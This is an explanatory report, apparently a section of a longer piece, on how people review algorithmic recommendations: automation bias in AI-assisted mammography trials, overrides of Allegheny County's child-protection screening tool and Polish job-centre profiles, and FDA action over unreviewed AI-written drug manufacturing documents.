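Breast cancer screening misses many cancers even when two people read each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening detected about 70% of cancers. The figure depends on how long one waits for missed cancers to appear. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, British researchers used records covering 39 months after each scan. By that measure, the first of the two readers caught 44% of cancers and Google's AI system caught 54%.

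### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each scan, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

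| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the suggestion was wrong, even they chose the wrong category more often than not. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that rated a scan as worse than it was.

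These figures fit the break-even condition for corrections that may themselves be wrong. Here c·r is the share of correct ratings after a wrong suggestion, and w is the share of wrong ratings after a correct one. With 30% of suggestions wrong, review is more accurate than accepting every suggestion only if c·r is more than 2.3 times w. The ratio was about 1.0 for the inexperienced group, 1.3 for the middle group and 2.6 for the very experienced group. Only the very experienced group did better than accepting every suggestion, but the margin was small and the group had only five members.

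The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones but didn't compare reading with AI to reading without it. The radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 scans without AI, so automation bias may not explain the whole gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures to practice, because the system was simulated and its error rate was so high.

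In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose cases that included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged. The readers' median detection rate for the cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Because the same readers had found far more of these cancers unaided, this is much better evidence of omission errors.

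The false alarms did no such harm. The share of these healthy women whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Low suspicion scores may have reassured the readers. The system scored each mark out of 100 and showed marks with scores as low as 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's scan with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her before they saw the marks, but only two did afterwards. The marks also showed readers where to look, whereas no mark pointed to a cancer the system had missed, as in the letter experiments at Sandia.

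Some laboratory results are more encouraging. In a Milan experiment summarised by AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in only about a third of cases. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested a real system on 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and found that readers were better at telling the two groups apart when they used AI.

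### MASAI: AI decides how many people read the scan

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Sixteen radiologists did the reading. In the AI group, it worked as follows:

1. An AI system called Transpara gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
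2. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read scans with a score of 10. The readers could see the score from the start.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious areas. The marks stayed hidden until the reader had looked through the scan without them.
4. The system labelled roughly the top 1% of scans as extra high risk. The researchers told readers to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false.
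5. The radiologists made the final decision and could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the results on interval cancers.

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
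|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

The cancer detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), although radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Only seven more women without cancer were recalled in the AI group.

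The score sorted the scans very effectively. Lång and colleagues analysed the first 39,996 women in the AI group, of whom screening found cancer in 244:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

This sorting made cancer common in one pile of scans and even rarer than usual in the other. Lång and colleagues intended this, because they expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers in a pile they knew contained many and to raise fewer false alarms in a pile they knew contained almost none. Airports do something similar by adding test images, but here the extra targets are real. The approach only works if the sorting is very good. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe calculated in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half of all scans would only raise the share with cancer from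 0.4% to 0.8%. In MASAI, one in 14 women with a score of 10 (about 7%) had cancer.

The radiologists often overrode the system. Among these women, it labelled 490 scans as extra high risk, and the radiologists recalled only 189 of the women, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have raised the total number of recalls by 35%. Some of the 301 may have had cancer too, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the overrides were right.

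False alarms reflect only commission errors, though Lång and colleagues took their unchanged number as a sign that automation bias had done no harm. If low AI scores had made radiologists careless, there would have been more interval cancers, so the later follow-up matters more. It found 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group.

That is good evidence that the new method was not much worse, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so it is weak evidence of an improvement. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on material from *The Lancet*, announced a 12% reduction without mentioning this uncertainty.

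Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. These percentages are the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its total was 420, compared with 355 in the group without AI. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may account for part of the difference. The percentage counts every extra cancer found at screening as a success. Some of them would probably have surfaced more than two years later, so finding them early may help. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to needless treatment.

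The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The least aggressive in situ cancers, which are the least likely ever to cause harm, were equally rare in both groups.

### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist has decided

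The German study PRAIM was more than four times as large but did not assign women at random. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Each of the 119 radiologists could choose whether to use AI software for each scan. A woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it. Vara, which makes the software, employs some of the researchers.

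The software had two functions. It tagged 57% of scans as normal, and radiologists saw this tag in their worklist before they opened a scan. It also had a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5% of scans it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read such a scan without seeing the AI's rating. The software alerted her only if she judged the scan normal, in which case it marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

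| Stage in the AI group | Scans |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| The radiologist judged it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| She changed her judgement | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts and changed their minds, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. The consensus conference did much to limit false alarms, since only half of the accepted alerts led to a recall. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

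Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway. The number of cancers among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected is also unknown. The researchers plan to look for them in two to three years of follow-up.

### What the free choice did to the results

The two groups were hard to compare because radiologists could choose which software to use. Some used the AI software to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of easy scans (59% were tagged normal, compared with 53% in the other group). Radiologists switched partly because the AI software initially lacked a useful zoom function and because annotations did not transfer well between programs at consensus conferences.

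The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. For each scan, they estimated the probability that a radiologist would read it with AI, based on which radiologists were involved and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then made the groups alike in both respects by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, and little weight to those that were almost certain to end up in one group.

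| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were about equal. The adjustment is reasonable, and several checks gave similar results, but it more than doubled the difference in detection and removed a clear increase in recalls. Some bias would remain if radiologists also chose their software for reasons not captured by the tag or their identity. MASAI's estimate doesn't depend on such an adjustment.

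The additional cancers also raise more concern about needless treatment than MASAI's do. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Was it worth reading the scans tagged as normal?

In the AI group, the AI tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Reviewers therefore caught some cancers the AI had missed, with about 94 needless recalls for each one. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged scan, so reading them all once would take almost 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found.

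Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The equivalent for an inspection agency would be to let an algorithm clear more than half of all premises without human review. The calculation leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which only follow-up can reveal.

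The tag may also have made radiologists less likely to find those cancers. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged scans in the AI group and 0.23 in the other group, where neither reader used the AI software to report. Either automation bias or the way radiologists chose their software could explain this difference. Radiologists in the AI group sent 5.2% of tagged scans to a consensus conference, compared with 5.1% in the other group, so they were not simply approving everything. With just 45 cancers in total, the difference in detection is suggestive at best.

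### Why trials show gains when experiments show harm

Recommendations were wrong far more often in the laboratory, for 12 of 40 scans in Dratsch's test set and 28 of 60 cases in Taib's. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports a more realistic figure from Norway, where the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

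A rough calculation shows how AI can cause a large harm in the laboratory and still bring a gain in practice. Take 100 cancers that radiologists would find unaided, of which the AI gives 13 a lower score. Suppose that a lower score affects readers as badly as a missed cancer did in Taib and colleagues' experiment, where detection fell from 71% to 39%. Readers would then find about 7 of the 13, a loss of 6 cancers. MASAI's AI group found 29 more cancers for every 100 found in the other group, so the benefit of correct recommendations could easily outweigh this loss. The trials are therefore consistent with the experiments, because they measure the net effect of the cancers that AI helps readers find and those it leads them to miss.

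The balance might be less favourable for some kinds of cancer. Radiologists in MASAI found more cancers overall with AI, but they found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 with AI and 40 without), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could well be chance, but an inspection agency that looked only at its overall results would not notice if its AI system tended to overlook one type of violation.

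The timing of the AI's output probably mattered too. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists could see the suggested category while choosing their own. In PRAIM, the alert appeared only after a radiologist's first judgement. It could prompt her to reconsider a scan she had passed, but never encourage her to pass one she found suspicious. False alerts therefore added some time and recalls but didn't cause missed cancers. MASAI also withheld the AI's marks until the end. But radiologists in both trials could see some of the AI's opinion beforehand, through MASAI's risk score and PRAIM's normal tag. Neither trial compared different timings, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the delay.

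Radiologists in laboratory studies also read alone, so no colleague can correct their mistakes. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every scan, and for 59% of women in the AI group only one of the two used the AI software. The other could catch a cancer that the AI had led her colleague to dismiss. In MASAI, only one radiologist read the scans of the roughly 92% of women with low or intermediate scores. Dropping the second reader apparently did little harm, because so few of these women had cancer.

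The experiments tested how people respond to wrong advice, while the trials compared whole ways of working. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises against averaging the results of such trials because they tested different things. One of them, the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found about 4% more cancers. The radiologists did not see the AI's results when they read the scans, so the AI could not sway their first judgement. MASAI's results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the sorting, the marks or the radiologists' overrides.

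Neither trial showed what happens after years of use. The advantage in MASAI grew from 20% in the first report to 29% in the second. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists' growing experience with the system and trust in it could explain the increase, though it could also be due to chance. More trust helps while the AI is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that it could turn into over-reliance once radiologists regard AI as safe. Radiologists could also lose skill, as researchers have reported of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. An AI system may also behave differently at other sites. The British researchers ran Google's system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care and found that its thresholds needed recalibrating.

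## Child-protection calls and job centres: the same formal power, used differently

Breast screening programmes often have a second reader and later learn about many of their misses. Officials who review a computer's recommendations often have neither advantage. They can also differ widely in how often they use their power to override the computer. Screeners at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, rejected about a third of their system's strongest recommendations, although each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. Clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than one in 100 of their system's recommendations.

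Like Boston's restaurant inspectors, staff in both jobs decide who gets limited official attention, though neither job is strictly inspection. Both accounts also describe past practice, since the main Allegheny figures end in December 2017 and Poland stopped using its system in 2019.

### The call screener's task

Hotlines in the United States receive more than 4 million calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, about 15,000 of them in Allegheny County, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call screener decides whether to *screen in* a call, which sends a social worker to investigate, or to screen it out. A child can die if the screener misses a real danger, but a needless investigation burdens the family.

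The screener hears the caller's account. She can also look up hundreds of items in the county's records on the children and adults involved, such as criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare services. Few people could weigh all of that during a shift, so in August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a single score:

1. For each child, one model estimates the probability that the county will place the child outside the home. Another estimates the probability of a further call about the child.
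2. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with about a twentieth of cases at each step.
3. The screener sees the highest score that any child on the call received from either model.
4. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in".

Despite its name, the label was a recommendation, and a screener could still screen out the call if her supervisor agreed. The score did not use what the caller had said, so the screener always had some evidence that the tool lacked.

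### A fault that produced wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong data. Its database queries sometimes returned zero for items that were not zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to study how screeners respond to wrong scores, because planting such errors in real child-protection cases would have been unethical.

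The researchers recalculated each score from corrected data and compared it with the score the screener had seen. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice to make. That left 11,802 calls. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

| Calls | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
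|---|---|
| Deserved the mandatory label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Deserved the label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Carried the label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Carried the label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Screeners did use the tool. After its launch, investigations shifted towards families with high scores, although the county still investigated about 45% of calls, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more.

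Screeners were also good at finding families whose scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they were about twice as likely to send an investigator if the correct score was higher than the one displayed. The results of the investigations gave some support to these decisions. Of the families visited in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

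Screeners can still find in the family's file something the tool has overlooked, whereas people in the Sandia image experiments did worst on objects the computer had not marked. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the call and the original records a key reason for the good results. They point out that screeners had learned to read those records before the tool existed, so people hired later might do worse.

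Screeners were less successful when scores were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated families with overestimated scores about as often as others with the same displayed score. This may be partly because a child's earlier removal from the home stands out in a file when the tool has missed it, but there may be nothing as obvious to show that a score is too high.

Screeners overrode an estimated 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels (the error-catch rate) and slightly under 34% of the correct ones (the false-reversal rate). At those rates, overrides would have made the labels more accurate only if at least about 40% of them had been wrong, and the true share was probably far lower. But a screener may still have been right to screen out a correctly labelled family if the caller had described nothing serious, because the label was not a judgement of the call. Judging by these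 rates, most overrides seem to have had nothing to do with the fault.

Screeners may never have noticed the fault. They saw only the final score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. The screeners seem to have corrected errors by forming their own view of each family. The researchers also warn that displaying the inputs could have backfired, because screeners might have trusted the display and stopped opening the files.

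The recalculated scores should be read with some caution because they can include later changes to a file, such as a new suspected perpetrator. If investigations led to such changes, some calls would look underestimated because a screener had sent an investigator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had much less effect than the faulty queries.

The increase in investigations of calls that deserved the mandatory label is also hard to explain. The rate for the whole group rose from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived, yet screeners investigated these calls at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. A low score can hardly have prompted more investigations. There may have been too few very low scores to measure the rate precisely, or the tool's arrival may have made screeners pay more attention to the records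 in general.

The county has since fixed the queries and kept the tool. The 2021 paper on expert consistency describes the county's model as predicting placement outside the home.

### Racial disparities

Screeners who depart from a score can treat families more or less fairly than the computer would. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They found nothing similar in Allegheny County, where the screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the tool arrived.

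*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of the county's decisions and included interviews with screeners. If the tool had decided alone, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The actual gap was 9 points. The main findings held in the researchers' *Extended Analysis* (2022), which used updated data the county supplied later.

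*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this result as workers reducing the tool's racial bias by overriding erroneous decisions. The narrower gap doesn't by itself show that the decisions they overrode were erroneous, because random overrides would narrow it too. If screeners reversed a share *p* of the tool's decisions by lottery, then:

new gap = (1 − 2p) × old gap

Reversing 27.5% of decisions at random would therefore shrink a gap of 20 points to 9. The screeners were surely not choosing at random. In the interviews, they described looking at the family's whole situation and allowing for things the tool could not take into account, and the results for underestimated scores suggest that they did use the records. But working out how much of the narrowing came from better judgement would require knowing which of the overridden families needed an investigation.

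A tool can also make its users' decisions fairer. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's score reduced racial disparities in investigations among children with low scores. The researchers suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. This is compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared workers using a tool with the tool alone, because the field experiment compared workers with and without a tool. The combination could be fairer than either the workers or the tool alone.

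### Three profiles for the unemployed

Until 2014, staff in Polish job centres chose each unemployed person's help from almost everything on offer. The government considered this inefficient. From May 2014, the law required every job centre to place each person in one of three profiles, and people could use only the kinds of help their profile allowed.

A 2018 judgment by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny (2018), describes how this worked:

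1. The software filled in the first eight of 24 answers from the person's registration, including age, sex, education and time out of work.
2. A clerk interviewed the person and entered the remaining answers. The person could reply freely, but the clerk had to choose from a fixed list.
3. The software converted the answers into points for distance from the labour market and for readiness to work. Long unemployment and low education were among the answers that scored highest.
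4. The points determined a profile. The clerk could accept it or choose another, but choosing another required a detailed justification in the file.

Profile I was for people likely to find work quickly, and very few were in it. About 70% were in profile II, which offered the widest range of help. The remaining 30% or so were in profile III, for people with serious difficulties or no interest in working, who could get group counselling, workshops and a few special programmes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that this formally excluded about a third of the unemployed from most job-market programmes. Someone given the wrong profile could therefore miss out on a training course or a grant.

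### Why clerks seldom changed a profile

Clerks overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas. Niklas had co-written a 2015 report on the system for Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights organisation that collected statistics from 100 job centres and interviewed officials and unemployed people.

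The national average hides large differences between job centres. The Tribunal noted that complete figures did not exist, but cited Panoptykon's data from 35 centres. Clerks in some centres changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while clerks in others almost never did, or did so only when the unemployed person applied in writing. Centres with similar numbers of unemployed people also differed substantially.

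We can't calculate what share of the wrong profiles clerks corrected, because nobody knows how many were wrong, but we can work out the maximum for any assumed error rate. If clerks changed 1% of profiles and 10% were wrong, they corrected at most a tenth of the errors, even if every change was justified. They could have corrected most of the errors only if fewer than 2% of profiles were wrong, which would be remarkable for a score based on 24 mostly multiple-choice answers. Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which reviews public spending, found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to profile III.

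Clerks may have had more influence than the override rate suggests. They had to interpret what people told them, and for one question they chose from 22 possible obstacles to finding work. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas describes job centres where the computer in effect made the decision and others where clerks adjusted the profile to what the person expected. A clerk who knew which answers scored highly could choose answers during the interview to get the profile she wanted. She would not have to justify this in writing, and it would not appear in the statistics, but it would leave a false record of the person's situation.

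According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks accepted the computer's choice mostly because they lacked time to consider cases in detail. They also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Having to justify a change in writing would have made both problems worse, because it took time and put the clerk's name to the decision, while a clerk who accepted a wrong profile could blame the software.

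Clerks may also have accepted the results because they believed the computer was objective, but the evidence for that is weaker. When the ministry surveyed all job centres, almost 45% of respondents said profiling did not help direct assistance better, about 35% found it useful, and the rest had no opinion. If many who doubted the system still accepted nearly all of its results, trust in the computer can't be the main reason. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research focused too much on reviewers' mental limitations. She identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on how clerks oversaw the Polish system.

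In June 2018 the Tribunal struck down the provision under which the ministry had set the profiling rules, because parliament, not a minister, must decide what personal data the state may collect for such a purpose. It found no fault with the lack of a separate appeal against a profile, and its ruling did not depend on whether clerks' review was adequate. The government then amended the law to abolish the system.

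### Whether officials trust computers too much

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether officials defer to computers because they are computers. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, while others believed the same prediction came from a human expert. If people trust computers more than they should, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

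In three experiments, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. This fits the Polish evidence that clerks accepted profiles for reasons other than trust in the computer. But it doesn't show that people check a computer's advice properly, because they could rely too much on both algorithms and experts. The Palisades analysts, for example, relied too much on reports written by people.

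The second experiment also tested for what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*, following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. Participants did this, but no more with advice from an algorithm than with advice from an expert. An official's override rate could look ordinary even if they accepted every unfavourable prediction about one group and questioned every such prediction about another.

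The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that experiment shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefit claims, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias. That is plausible but hard to verify, and selective adherence may not exist among officials. The experiments are therefore better evidence that it can happen than that officials usually do it.

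### Information, working conditions or something else

The contrast between the two agencies has an obvious explanation that is only partly right, namely that Allegheny's screeners had independent information and enough time to use it, while Polish clerks had neither.

| | Allegheny County | Polish job centres |
|---|---|---|
| What the computer produced | A score, and a label on the highest-risk calls | One of three profiles |
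| What else the reviewer had | The caller's account and the family's records | An interview and registration data |
| What an override required | A supervisor's approval, but only for screening out a labelled call | A detailed written justification |
| Recorded overrides | 34% of labelled calls | Just under 1% of profiles |
| Whether researchers could identify wrong recommendations | Yes, those caused by the fault | No |

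Polish clerks had information that the computer lacked, because they had just spoken to the person. A clerk might notice that someone was exhausted from caring for a parent, or had better prospects than the questionnaire suggested. But most of what she heard had already entered the score through the answers she selected, whereas nothing a caller told an Allegheny screener affected the score. The clerk's information was therefore less independent of the score than the screener's, but it was still good enough to justify a change in more than one case in 100.

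Clerks could not have found some of the system's other faults by learning more about the person. Mazur's case study of the profiling algorithm identified discrepancies between the law and the software that went far beyond adapting legal rules for a computer and reflected political decisions. As a result, a clerk could apply a rule that parliament had never made, however well they conducted the interview.

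Earlier experience of working without the computer is also a poor explanation for the difference. Allegheny's screeners worked without a score before 2016, but Polish clerks also chose help individually before 2014. The effort of overriding cannot explain the difference by itself either, since the supervisor's approval needed in Allegheny sounds at least as demanding as the written justification needed in Poland. Supervisors' reactions may matter more. Polish clerks feared criticism for changing the computer's result, whereas Allegheny's supervisors evidently approved many changes.

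Working conditions are a better-supported explanation, and the best evidence comes from within Poland. All job centres there used the same software, questionnaire and legal rules, and their clerks had the same kinds of information, yet clerks in some offices changed profiles fairly often while those in others almost never did. Differences in the local population could explain some of this, but local management and customs are more likely to explain such large gaps, especially between offices of similar size. However, an office that changed many profiles may just have been giving in to people who complained.

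Apart from information and working conditions, the two agencies also differ in incentives, feedback and software design. Allegheny could investigate only about 45% of calls, so a screener who rejected a label freed an investigator for another family, while a Polish clerk who changed a profile mainly created more paperwork. A screener who misses a dangerous home may later learn that a child has died, but a clerk would seldom find out that a different profile would have got someone a job. The county's tool gave most calls only a score, which left the decision to the screener, whereas the Polish software proposed a complete decision that the clerk only had to accept.

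Comparing only two agencies that differ in so many ways can't show how much each difference contributed. The Polish ministry could have learned more from its own job centres by giving clerks more time per interview in one random selection of centres and dropping the written justification in another. An independent adviser could then have interviewed a sample of the same jobseekers, without seeing their profiles, to check whether the clerks' extra changes were corrections.

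## Drug manufacturing: when a person must approve what AI wrote

Clerks in Polish job centres had to approve one of three profiles for each person. Someone who approves an AI-written procedure for making a drug may have to judge hundreds of statements and also notice what the procedure leaves out. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told a drug maker that it had broken the law by failing to review such documents. European regulators have drafted rules for AI in drug factories, and the EU's general AI law explicitly mentions automation bias. All of them rely on human review, but there is very little evidence of how well people review AI-written documents.

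### The quality unit

A patient can't see whether a cream contains bacteria, and a laboratory can test only a few samples from each batch. Regulators therefore control how firms make drugs as well as what they sell. The manufacturing rules are called good manufacturing practice (GMP).

In the United States, these rules require every drug maker to have a *quality unit*, a person or group with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, procedures and finished drugs. Much of its work consists of checking three kinds of document:

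- A *specification* lists the tests that an ingredient or product must pass.
- A *master production record* is the recipe that staff follow for every batch.
- A *batch record* shows what staff did when they made one particular batch.

The quality unit must approve specifications and master records before anyone uses them, and review each batch record before the firm releases the batch. A mistake in a batch record usually concerns one batch, but staff will repeat a mistake in the master record every time they make the drug.

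### What the FDA found at Purolea

In October 2025, FDA investigators visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the plant. The firm released products without testing them for microbes and trusted its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that they were reliable. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

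Purolea told investigators that it used AI agents (AI systems that can carry out tasks with some independence) to help it comply with FDA rules. It had used them to create specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA did not forbid this, but wrote that a firm using AI this way must check that the documents are accurate and comply with the rules. Purolea's failure to do so violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

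Investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without *process validation*, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the right quality. The firm replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. This is an omission error, and reading the AI's documents more closely might not have prevented it, because the procedures could have matched the specifications and still left out validation. To notice the gap, a reviewer would have had to know the rules already or look them up elsewhere.

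Purolea had already stopped production when the FDA wrote to it. If it resumes and uses AI for such work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation. The consultant may be more useful than the extra review, because a quality unit can't notice that a requirement is missing if it doesn't know the requirement exists.

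The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist described the letter as believed to be the first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a violation of drug manufacturing rules. But it is limited evidence about human review, because the FDA did not report how many errors the AI's documents contained or whether anyone at the firm had tried to check them. The plant also had insects in it and did no microbial testing, which would have put it in serious trouble even without AI. The case shows what can happen when nobody reviews AI output properly, but not how many errors a competent quality unit would have caught.

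### How much review is enough?

Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later repeated the demand in stronger terms. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), citing Inside Health Policy, quotes him as saying that an expert from the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any AI output before the firm acts on it. He said the FDA would treat over-reliance, meaning using AI in place of expert judgement, as a violation. The letter had required only an "authorized" person, so by saying "expert" Davis added a condition that would matter at a firm like Purolea.

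Neither statement specifies how thorough the review must be. In the article, lawyers at Epstein Becker Green suggest that firms might review less as they gather evidence that a tool is reliable, which would preserve more of the time AI saves. The lawyers expect that, without clearer guidance, quality staff will be reluctant to review less because they could be held responsible for violations.

The break-even condition partly supports the lawyers' idea, since reviewing a very reliable tool's output can do more harm than good. But the evidence of reliability must come from the same kind of work. A tool that drafts good cleaning procedures may still write bad specifications, so its record on procedures doesn't justify relaxing review of specifications.

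### Europe's draft Annex 22

*Annex 22* is a proposed AI annex to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, and published it for consultation in July 2025. It would apply to AI models in "critical" applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For example, it would cover a model that decides whether to accept or reject a product.

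For critical applications, the draft allows only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI there, including large language models, which write text. They may use it for non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for making sure its output is suitable.

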